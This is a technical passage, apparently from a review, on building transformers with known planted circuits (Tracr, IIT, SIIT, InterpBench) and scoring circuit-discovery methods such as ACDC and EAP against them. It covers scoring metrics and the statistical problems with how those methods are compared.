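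*Weights to Code* (2026) works in the opposite direction, training a transformer whose architecture follows RASP's operations and then extracting a program from the learned weights. This could supply more natural test models, but the extraction is itself an interpretability method, so researchers would have to validate it before using its programs as answer keys.

### Why compiled circuits are too easy to find

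In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, the 18 false edges have no effect on the output. Thirteen of them begin or end at an idle component. The other five connect active components, but the sender writes only along directions that the receiver does not read. For example, the edge from MLP 1 to the query of head 2 carries `is_x`, but that query depends only on positions and the constant. A method that ablates edges one at a time can reject all 18 with any threshold above zero. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, many edges have small effects, and the difficulty is deciding which of them belong to the circuit.

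Gupta and colleagues list general differences between Tracr models and trained ones. Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and the model uses only a small part of its activations for the task. It also has no *superposition*, the overlapping storage that lets a trained network represent more features than it has dimensions. For `frac_prevs`, they compared histograms of the weights in three models. The KL divergence between the histograms of the compiled model and an ordinarily trained one was 6.87, compared with 0.16 between the ordinarily trained model and one trained to follow the same circuit as the compiled model.

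The difference affects how discovery methods score. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled models and on models trained to follow the same circuits. ACDC's AUROC for edges was at least as high on the compiled model as on the trained one on all but five tasks, which suggests that compiled circuits are easier to find.

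A model can have mostly zero weights without being artificial. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies transformers whose training forces most weights to zero, leaving compact circuits. It points out that these models acquired their structure in training, whereas a Tracr model's weights are readable because of the compiler. A Tracr model also contains only the planted circuit. This makes it closer to a known substance in clean buffer than to a spike-in, because no other computation can interfere with the measurement.

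Lindner and colleagues suggest making the models less transparent by rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with individual dimensions. This would stop a researcher from reading off `is_x` directly, but it would make little difference when testing circuit discovery methods, because ACDC and EAP work with whole signal vectors and their scores would stay the same.

Nobody treats success on compiled models as enough to validate a method, and Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that failure is informative, since a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret the simpler ones Tracr produces. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a method might rely on features that only trained models have.

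When an attention head in a Tracr model selects a single token, its scores are so far apart that a slight change to the query barely changes the attention weights. EAP relies on gradients, so it would give the query edge a score near zero, even if replacing the whole signal would make the head attend to a different token. Attention in a trained model is usually less extreme, so EAP could fail on Tracr models and still do better on the models it was designed for. A failure by a method that measures each edge's effect directly would be stronger evidence against that method.

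### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled models more realistic by forcing their variables to share directions. They shrink the residual stream from $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$ with a single $D \times d$ matrix $W$. Whenever a component writes to the stream, $W$ compresses its output, and whenever a component reads from the stream, the transpose of $W$ expands the signal back to $D$ dimensions. All the compiled weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only $W$, to minimise the average over inputs $x$ of

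$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(x) + \sum_{i} \left\lVert h_i(x) - \hat{h}_i(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error in the final output. The second penalises differences between $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_i$, the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and compressed models, even when the compressed model's final output is correct.

Compression reduced the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to six with almost no loss of performance. Lindner and colleagues examined a version compressed to eight dimensions. The input direction for "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions. The compression had removed the directions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and the directions for the positions overlapped. This resembles the superposition that researchers had found in smaller trained networks.

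The overlap makes the model more realistic, but it also makes the ground-truth circuit less certain. The directions for `is_x` and for the input token "x" partly overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Head 2 reads `is_x` through its value input, so in the compressed model it could also get some of the signal directly from the input. The program has no such edge, so a method that reported it would be scored as wrong even though it correctly described the compressed model.

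The compressed model departed more clearly from the key on a second program, which sorts a list of distinct numbers by computing each number's target position and moving the number there. The model was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how the two models store the target position. The compiled model stores it as a category, with a separate direction for each position, while the compressed model seems to store it as a number along a single direction. Compression had changed the mechanism even though only $W$ could change and the second term of the loss penalised such changes.

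Compression also doesn't make it any harder to reject edges that touch an idle component, which are the easiest to reject. `frac_prevs` has 13 of these edges. An idle component outputs a vector of zeros, which stays zero when multiplied by any $W$. Its own weights are frozen, so it can't start using its inputs either. Giving idle components realistic weights and activity requires training the rest of the network too, which is why Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to match Tracr's circuits.

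## Training a transformer to use a chosen circuit

Ordinary training produces realistic weights, but it rewards only correct outputs, so gradient descent determines the mechanism. To plant a circuit, researchers have to reward the right intermediate steps as well. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to do this, *interchange intervention training* (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted to build human knowledge into networks to help them generalise, but the same procedure can produce a test network with a known circuit.

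### Making the same swap in two models

IIT requires an algorithm, a network and a map between them. The algorithm is a short program with named intermediate variables, and the map assigns each variable to a part of the network, such as one attention head. Each training step uses a base input, a source input and one of the variables. The algorithm runs on the base input, but with the chosen variable set to its value on the source input. The network also runs on the base input, but with the activation of the part assigned to that variable replaced by its activation on the source input. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's.

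Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each input and outputs "true" if both variables are true. The network has two hidden units, one for each variable:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

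With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping the first variable makes the algorithm combine "true" from the source with "true" from the base and output "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, which is below its threshold, and outputs "false". Each hidden unit contains a little of the other input, and the network reaches its threshold only with those small contributions. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which gives 32 cases. The network's output differs from the algorithm's in 6 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the outputs match, is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised this to 100% without changing the network's output for any ordinary input.

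In general, let $\mathrm{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on base input $b$ when $V$ has the value it takes on source input $s$. For an algorithm $H$, a network $N$ and a map $\Pi$ from variables to parts of the network, the loss for a variable $V$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \ell\big(\mathrm{Int}(H, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{Int}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy for categories or squared error for numbers. The swapped-in value comes from the network's own run on the source input, so the gradient reaches the earlier weights through both runs.

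Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that the two give the same output after every matched swap.

### What the swaps miss

IIT never intervenes on parts of the network that the map leaves out. Gupta and colleagues show the problem with an algorithm that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that the mapped node computes $m = 3x$, the two unmapped nodes compute $u = x + 2$ and $v = -x$, and the network outputs their sum. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the possible swaps give:

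| Node swapped | $m$ | $u$ | $v$ | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| $m$ | 15 | 3 | −1 | 17 | 17 |
| $u$ | 3 | 7 | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| $v$ | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 | 5 |

IIT makes only the swap in the second row, so this network has perfect accuracy and zero loss. Yet its output depends on $u$ and $v$, whose variable parts cancel in normal operation. A discovery method that reported all three nodes would describe the network correctly, but two of them would count as errors against the answer key.

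In a retrospective, Gupta explains why the proof doesn't rule this out. Geiger and colleagues borrow a definition of abstraction that covers interventions on every part of the network, but their loss tests only the mapped parts. Zero loss therefore establishes a weaker relation than the definition requires.

### Strict interchange intervention training

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict IIT (SIIT), also swaps nodes outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. If $U$ is an unmapped node and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input, the *strictness loss* is

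$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; \mathrm{Int}(N, b, s, U)\big).$$

In the example above, swapping $u$ gives 9 where the correct output is 5, so the loss is no longer zero. A third term, the *behaviour loss* $\ell(y_b, N(b))$, penalises wrong outputs when nobody intervenes on the network.

The training loop takes a batch of base and source inputs and updates the weights three times:

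1. Choose one of the algorithm's variables at random, swap it in both models, and update the network to reduce the IIT loss.
2. Choose an unmapped node at random, swap it in the network, and update to reduce the strictness loss.
3. Run the network without a swap and update to reduce the behaviour loss.

The loop repeats until the network passes both kinds of swap on validation inputs. Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) measures the second kind as the share of swaps on unmapped nodes that leave the output unchanged.

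Training on one kind of swap partly interferes with training on the other. In a test on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues got the best results when they gave the strictness loss half the weight of the other terms. A lower weight let unmapped nodes affect the output more often, and a higher weight made the network match the algorithm less well. On some tasks the result also depended heavily on the random seed. The researchers had also considered freezing the weights outside the circuit or blocking gradients from reaching them, among other remedies. Gupta recalls that none worked as well as the strictness loss, which was also the simplest. This may be because the untrained nodes kept adding noise to a very small residual stream, whereas the strictness loss shrank their outputs.

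Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that swapping one unmapped node at a time could also miss two spare heads that cover for each other. When a swap corrupts one, the other still supplies what the network uses, so the strictness loss stays low. In their version, each unmapped node has a 50% chance of being swapped, so training often corrupts several at once. They also sum the three losses and make a single update, which they found worked only after they changed the optimiser's settings so that it relied less on past gradients.

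### Building InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with planted circuits. In 85 of them, the circuit implements a program compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench.

The compiled transformer serves as the algorithm, and a new transformer with random initial weights learns to match it. The new transformer has the same number of layers but up to four attention heads per layer, whereas Tracr's models usually have one or two. The map assigns each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The extra heads are outside the circuit, so a discovery method should reject them. In the model for `frac_prevs`, the circuit consists of the first layer's MLP and one head in the second layer. The other heads and the second layer's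 MLP are outside it.

Gupta and colleagues trained the first 16 models with the original loop, on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs each, until IIA and SIIA both reached 100% on the validation data. This usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. They later added 69 models, which they trained with the changes from Anders and Garriga-Alonso. The scores of these later models range from about 99.6% to 100%.

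The remaining model performs IOI with a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. The model has six layers with four heads each. Its algorithm has three steps, one each for the duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. The map assigns each step to a whole layer, so a method can identify a step's layer but not its location within that layer.

### Checking the plant before using it

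High IIA shows that the mapped nodes do what the algorithm specifies. To check that the other nodes do nothing, Gupta and colleagues swapped every node in turn and measured the results in two ways. One measure, the *node effect*, is the share of swaps after which the model no longer gives the correct output. For models that output numbers, a change of less than 0.05 doesn't count.

The second measure, for models that output categories, registers changes in the probabilities even when the top answer stays the same. Let $D_b$ be the KL divergence between the model's output on the base input and the correct answer for that input. Let $D_s$ be the divergence from the same answer when the model runs on the source input instead, and $D_V$ the divergence when it runs on the base input with node $V$ swapped. The normalized KL divergence is

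$$d_V = \frac{D_V - D_b}{D_s - D_b}.$$

It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if swapping the node does as much damage as replacing the entire input.

On both measures, the nodes inside and outside the circuit formed clearly separate groups in the Tracr and SIIT models. In models trained with plain IIT, many nodes outside the circuit had large effects, so the problem in the $3x + 2$ example also arises in practice. Among the first 16 SIIT models, the largest effect of any node outside the circuit was 9%, in the `frac_prevs` model. In nearly all the other models, the largest such effect was 1% or less.

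The check can also catch errors inside the circuit. In a model that copies its input, one node listed in the circuit had no effect. A discovery method that correctly left it out would lose points.

The same measurement on GPT-2 small separates the circuit from the rest of the model much less clearly. Heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had an average effect of only 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for heads outside it, and some outside heads had larger effects than some inside. The model's first MLP changed the output in 99.9% of swaps, although the published circuit doesn't include it.

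### When ablations disagree

SIIT trains with resampling, so a more independent check uses a different kind of ablation. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with mean and zero ablation. These are the ranges of node effects, in percent, for four of the models:

| Model's task | Nodes | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | In the circuit | 100 | 71–80 | 72–97 |
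| | Outside it | 0–9 | 0–9 | 0–43 |
| Fraction of opening tokens minus fraction of closing tokens | In the circuit | 71–99 | 61–76 | 82–98 |
| | Outside it | 0 | 0 | 0–100 |
| Detecting spam | In the circuit | 100 | 22 | 0 |
| | Outside it | 0 | 0 | 0–10 |
| Classifying emojis as positive or negative | In the circuit | 100 | 31 | 29 |
| | Outside it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation confirms the separation, but in seven of the 16 models, zeroing some node outside the circuit changed more than 5% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

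The strictness loss may explain this result. It penalizes an unmapped node only if swapping its value changes the output, so a node that writes the same vector for every input incurs no penalty. Later nodes can then come to depend on that vector as a constant. Zero ablation removes the constant, while resampling and mean ablation leave it unchanged. Most of the nodes in question fit this explanation, since their outputs were small and varied little. At least one, the last MLP in a model that counts words by length, doesn't fit it well, and Gupta and colleagues left its role unexplained.

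In the spam detector, zero-ablating nodes has no effect inside the planted circuit and some effect outside it. This is the opposite of what should happen, so it is hard to treat zero ablation as the better test. If a circuit is the set of parts that carry information about the input, the zero-ablation results are only weak evidence against these planted circuits. But the circuit sometimes needs constants that the rest of the network supplies, and a discovery method based on zero ablation may reasonably report the nodes that supply them.

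Ablating every node outside the circuit at once causes a more serious problem. With mean ablation, two of the 16 models kept perfect accuracy, but several fell below 75%. In the `frac_prevs` model, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 29% stayed within 0.1, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many nodes pushes the network into unfamiliar states, as it does in ordinary models. However, if a node's output were constant, replacing it with its mean would change nothing. Some of these nodes' outputs must therefore vary, if only from one token position to the next, and effects too small to count individually may add up.

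The later models, which were trained with several unmapped nodes swapped at once, seem to do better. When Geng and colleagues resampled everything outside the circuit in ten of them, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model 97.3% to 100% of the time. This isn't a direct comparison, since these models were trained with this kind of ablation.

Geng and colleagues also found that the planted circuits are less certain for edges than for nodes. InterpBench's answer key lists the edges of each circuit, but SIIT swaps whole nodes and never tests an edge separately. A circuit node can therefore send useful signals along edges that the key omits. The key lists 30 edges for one model, but Geng and colleagues kept all 587 edges that leave a circuit node to be sure of reproducing the planted computation. This larger set isn't a precise key either, because it includes those edges whether or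 not they matter. They left out a second IOI model in the released collection because they couldn't find a working set of edges for it.

### How realistic the models are

SIIT models have weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models, as the histograms for `frac_prevs` showed. But a histogram doesn't show how the weights are arranged, so Gupta and colleagues also compared how the models respond to a discovery method, ACDC. They ran it at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected at each one, and recorded the model's accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracy of SIIT models had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinarily trained models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models.

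Plain IIT models scored 0.86, slightly higher than SIIT models. Forcing the spare nodes to do nothing may make a network a little less natural, but Gupta and colleagues think the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The SIIT models also had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models were almost perfect. EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, while ACDC doesn't, so the first two could do badly on these models because of how they were trained and still work well on a language model.

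The models are also small and simple. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the role of every component in 84 of the circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* These circuits have 163 components in total, an average of 1.94 each, and some have only one. Nearly three-quarters of the components are MLPs. Many of the tasks, such as squaring each number or checking whether it is prime, need little more than a lookup table.

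The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, found that 48 of the same 84 models have circuits identical to those of eight others, if the three inputs to each attention head are treated as one. An average score over all 84 would therefore give a few simple circuits a lot of weight. Tan and colleagues also excluded one model because its released version was defective. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had already warned that some of the first models didn't work as intended or had only memorised their answers, and recommended five, including `frac_prevs`, as the most robust.

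Like Tracr's models, these have no normalization layers. Each also performs only one task, whereas a language model's components take part in many. The strictness loss makes spare nodes inactive only on inputs from the task itself, so corrupting a prompt with unusual tokens could activate them. Corrupted prompts therefore have to come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Planting several circuits in one model

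Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the models more like language models by training one transformer to perform several tasks with overlapping circuits. They hoped this would produce *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in ordinary networks.

They designed circuits by hand for four tasks, such as checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters. They first trained each circuit into its own transformer to check that a transformer could implement it. They then combined the tasks, starting every input with a token that identifies the task and assigning one attention head to read it. The circuits share MLPs but use separate attention heads.

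Interchange interventions are harder to define in such a model. If the base input is a string of parentheses and the source is a string of letters, a swap can give the parenthesis task a letter it has no rule for. Restricting swaps to inputs from the same task would avoid this, but then training could never test the head that reads the task token. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced each unusable token with a random one from the right vocabulary. This gives every swap a defined answer, though some answers are arbitrary.

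They released the trained models but ran out of time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic. They had planned to test the models with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features, but recognised that if the autoencoder didn't find the expected features, either the autoencoder or the planting could be at fault. Researchers therefore need to verify a planted circuit with a method other than the one it is meant to test. For models with several circuits, this means checking that each task's nodes affect other tasks only where they were designed to.

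### Later planted models

Researchers have continued to use SIIT, mostly to plant more small circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses it to train the same program into transformers with two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. These transformers are a positive control for methods that compare networks, since such methods should detect the shared mechanism despite the differences in size.

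Khan and colleagues used InterpBench to test how well an AI agent can explain a circuit once it has been found. They gave the agent the correct circuit and asked it what each component does. The best of four language models chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of the components. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI models because an agent might remember the published analysis of IOI instead of working it out from experiments.

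Planting circuits is still unreliable. Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 TracrBench programs and got only eight usable models. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's outputs on new inputs. InterpBench had already used 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, so the remaining programs may have been harder than average.

Gupta is pessimistic about using SIIT on larger models. Getting it to work even on Tracr programs took a long time, and the number of possible interventions grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The retrospective calls the project elegant but "completely useless". This seems too harsh, because researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026 to test discovery methods, scores and AI agents. But the evidence supports Gupta's concern about scale. The largest graph in Tan and colleagues' test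 set has 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

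## Scoring discovery methods against the planted circuit

When a network has a planted circuit, researchers know whether each edge belongs to it. A discovery method keeps some edges and rejects the rest, so researchers can score it by counting how many edges it classifies correctly. Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery this way in 2023, and most later comparisons have done the same. Several choices about how to count can change which method scores best.

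### Counting right and wrong edges

Suppose a network has 200 edges, of which an experimenter planted 10. A method returns 20 edges, and 8 of them are right:

| | In the planted circuit | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 8 | 12 |
| Rejected | 2 | 178 |

*Recall* is the share of the true edges that the method returned, here 8/10 = 0.8. *Precision* is the share of the returned edges that are true, 8/20 = 0.4. The *false-positive rate* is the share of the false edges that the method returned, 12/190 ≈ 0.063.

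A false-positive rate of 6% sounds good and a precision of 40% doesn't, but both describe the same 12 mistakes. The false-positive rate divides them by the 190 edges that the method could have wrongly returned, while precision depends on how they compare with the 8 correct ones. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of all edges that are true, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

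Precision falls as true edges become rarer. In a network with 2,000 edges and the same 10 true ones, a method with the same recall and false-positive rate would return about 126 false edges along with 8 true ones, for a precision of 6%. A researcher investigating what each returned edge does would spend nearly all of their effort on false edges.

### From one circuit to a ranking

Recall and precision score a single circuit, but the circuit a method returns depends on a setting that controls the number of edges: the threshold τ in ACDC, the penalty λ in subnetwork probing (SP), and the number of edges $k$ in EAP and EAP-IG. A setting that returns more edges raises recall and usually lowers precision. To compare methods without choosing a single setting, researchers run each method over a range of settings and plot recall against the false-positive rate, which gives the receiver operating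 characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the empty circuit, where both rates are 0, to the full network, where both are 1.

The AUROC is the area under this curve. For a method that gives every edge $e$ a score $s_e$, it equals

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|F|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{u \in F}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_t > s_u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s_u)\right],$$

where $T$ is the set of true edges, $F$ is the set of false ones, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is the share of true–false pairs that the method puts in the right order, with ties counting half.

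The invented network has 10 × 190 = 1,900 such pairs. If the method outputs only the set of edges it keeps, it orders 8 × 178 = 1,424 pairs correctly and 2 × 12 = 24 wrongly, and the other 452 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,424 + 226)/1,900, or 0.87. This looks strong even though most of the edges in the circuit are wrong. The AUROC would be the same in the network with 2,000 edges, where precision is 6%, because it depends on recall and the false-positive rate but not on how rare the true edges are. The correctly ordered pairs all include one of the 178 false edges that the method rejected, and such edges are easy to reject in a compiled model.

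*Average precision* is stricter. It is the mean of the circuit's precision measured after each true edge is added, with edges added in the method's ranked order. A random ranking scores about $\pi$, which is 0.05 here, instead of 0.5.

When the curve has few points, the score also depends on how researchers join them. With a single point, straight lines to the two corners give the 0.87 above. Conmy and colleagues draw steps instead, so a method gets no credit for a level of recall until it reaches that level. On the same circuit, steps give 0.8 × (1 − 0.063), or 0.75.

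### Nodes, edges and thresholds

Researchers also have to decide whether to score nodes or edges. It is easier to score well on nodes, since a method can find every component of a circuit and still connect them wrongly. Converting nodes into edges can also add errors, as the `frac_prevs` circuit shows. Its nodes are the input, one MLP, one attention head and the output, and four edges connect them if each head counts as having a single input. Gupta and colleagues convert the nodes found by node SP into edges by keeping every edge whose two ends are both in the circuit. Even if node SP found exactly the right nodes, this rule would produce six edges, and the two false ones, from the input and the MLP straight to the output, would lower its edge score.

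When Gupta and colleagues merge the query, key and value inputs of each head, they count the whole connection as selected if a method selects any of the three. They do this because their training procedure fixes what each head does but not which of its inputs carries the signal. The rule prevents unfair penalties, but the score can't show whether a method picked the right input.

AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but anyone who uses a discovery method on a new network has to choose one. If researchers pick the threshold that works best on the test models, they are using the known circuits to tune the method, and the resulting precision and recall will be too optimistic. Giving the method the size of the true circuit is a milder form of the same problem, because nobody knows the right size for a circuit in a language model. Geng and colleagues use the size of each known circuit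 as the budget for discovery, which suits their purpose of comparing circuits of equal size. When the returned circuit has as many edges as the true one, precision and recall are equal, because there is one false edge for every missing edge. Tan and colleagues chose settings on 25 planted models and then tested every method on 16 others, which is closer to what a user would have to do.

### Why five models were too few

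Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks. For three of them, they used circuits that people had found in pretrained models as the answer key. These tasks were IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and the completion of Python documentation in a smaller model. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The other two tasks used Tracr models, one running `frac_prevs` and one reversing a sequence. ACDC had a higher AUROC than SP on IOI, Greater-Than and sequence reversal, but not on Python documentation or `frac_prevs`.

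This result couldn't have shown a statistically significant difference between the methods, and neither could one method winning on every model. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a standard way to compare two methods run on the same models. It ranks the differences between their scores by size and checks whether one method's wins outweigh its losses by more than chance would explain. The *p*-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large if the methods were equally good. With $n$ models and no ties, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is $2/2^n$, when one method wins on every model. For five models this is 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. For 16 models it is about 0.00003.

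The scores also depended heavily on how the experimenters ran the methods. ACDC did poorly on both Tracr models in the main test, which used resampling, but recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when Conmy and colleagues replaced signals with zeros instead. The poor result was to be expected for `frac_prevs`, because resampling can't detect its position edges. ACDC also did better on IOI with KL divergence than with the logit difference, and it did well on the documentation task with the task's own metric. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a similar result from later work on IOI, in which each combination of method and metric found a different incomplete set of heads. An AUROC therefore applies only to a method used with a particular ablation and metric.

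### InterpBench's ranking

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the first 16 InterpBench models. They varied τ for ACDC and λ for both versions of SP, and used ten steps for EAP-IG. ACDC and SP measured damage to the output with KL divergence for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy and absolute error.

They reported a *p*-value for each pair of methods and an effect size, the Vargha–Delaney $\hat{A}_{12}$. This is the probability that the first method's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the second method's on another random choice, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. For ACDC against each of the others, they found:

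| ACDC compared with | *p*-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

Plain EAP clearly lost to all four other methods, and ACDC also clearly beat node SP. The top of the ranking is much less certain. Gupta and colleagues say that ACDC is significantly better than edge SP, but the effect size of 0.541 is too small to count even as a small effect on their own scale. The difference is also no longer significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons, which lowers the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.005 because there are ten pairs of methods.

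They also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, which doesn't follow from a *p*-value of 0.099. The data are compatible with both equal performance and a modest advantage for ACDC. ACDC's effect size against EAP-IG is slightly larger than its effect size against edge SP. The safest reading is that ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP lead the other methods, and that 16 models are too few to rank the three.

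The paper incorrectly names its statistical test as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples. The numbers fit the paired signed-rank test instead. The smallest *p*-value in the comparison, for edge SP against EAP, is 0.000031. This is $2/2^{16}$ after rounding, the lowest value a two-sided signed-rank test can give with 16 pairs. A U test on two sets of 16 scores with an effect size of 0.541 would give a *p*-value of roughly 0.7, but the paper reports 0.028. The error does little harm, because the paired test is the better choice when every method runs on the same models.

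A more serious problem is that the 16 models may not be 16 independent tests. In eight of them, every node in the circuit has exactly the same measured effect under each kind of ablation, which suggests that the circuit has only one node. For these models, the methods mostly have to find one MLP. Tan and colleagues found many identical circuits in the full collection, which also suggests that the tests overlap. If several models pose nearly the same problem, a method that happens to be good at it wins several times, and the *p*-value overstates the evidence.

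Case 33, a model that decides whether each token's length is odd or even, is an exception to the overall ranking because every method except plain EAP beat ACDC. Gupta and colleagues left the reason for future work. The model appears to be one of those with a single circuit node. If so, its circuit has very few edges, and misplacing one would lower AUROC a lot. One exception in 16 doesn't overturn the ranking, but it shows that the method with the best average isn't always the best for a particular network.

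### The small-gradient problem

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients in their models could explain why SP and plain EAP did worse than ACDC. If they are right, part of the ranking wouldn't hold for a language model.

Small gradients can't change EAP's ranking of edges unless they shrink unevenly or become unreliable. An EAP score is a change in signal multiplied by a gradient, so if every gradient in a model were a thousand times smaller, every score would be too. The edges would stay in the same order, and the AUROC would be identical apart from rounding errors.

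Near-perfect training could cause this in two ways, depending on the loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $p$ holds the model's probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The gradient is about a hundred times smaller on a prompt where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9999 than on one where it gives 0.99, so an average over prompts would mostly reflect the few where that probability is lowest.

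With absolute error, the gradient doesn't shrink. It is +1 if the output is slightly too high and −1 if it is slightly too low. In a nearly perfect model, these errors may have no consistent sign, so the contributions of different prompts can cancel. An edge can then get a score near zero even though corrupting it would ruin every output.

Both problems affect EAP-IG less, because it takes most of its gradients at blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, where the output is usually further from the correct answer. The InterpBench results are consistent with this explanation. Both methods use gradients, but EAP came last while EAP-IG was in the leading group.

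The explanation works less well for SP. Edge SP also uses gradient descent, yet it did nearly as well as ACDC. It trains its masks while mixing corrupted signals into the network, so it doesn't depend on the gradient at the clean input either. Node SP's lower score may come partly from the rule that turns its nodes into edges.

The small gradients are not an obvious reason to doubt ACDC's lead over node SP, although the scoring rule might be. Plain EAP's last place is much weaker evidence of how it would do on a language model, because a language model's predictions are rarely so close to perfect. A direct test would be to save a planted model at several stages of training, confirm that the circuit is intact at each, and see whether EAP's AUROC falls as the gradients shrink.

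### A second comparison

Tan and colleagues ran the same five methods again on their 16 test models, 15 of which came from InterpBench. They left out models with duplicate circuits and fixed some settings in advance, including whether to rank edges by the raw score or its absolute value. In the table below, the AUROC covers every threshold available for each method. For the last two columns, each method could return no more edges than the true circuit has.

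| Method | Median AUROC | Mean average precision | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Edge SP | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node SP | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Plain EAP is no longer last; it comes close to ACDC and EAP-IG on AUROC and has the highest median recall of the five methods. InterpBench's models all score close to 100% on their training objectives, so if near-perfect training makes gradients small, most of these models should have small gradients too. This suggests that small gradients alone are not enough to make EAP fail. But the two comparisons used different models and settings, so they don't show why EAP came last in the first one.

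The table also shows that AUROC makes the methods look more accurate than they are. ACDC has a median AUROC of 0.979, but it typically misses more than two-fifths of the true circuit's edges when it may return no more edges than that circuit has. The median true circuit in this test contains only 5.7% of the network's edges. The methods find the remaining edges if they can return more. When EAP-IG returns 10% of all edges, its median recall is 1, but its median precision is only 0.289.

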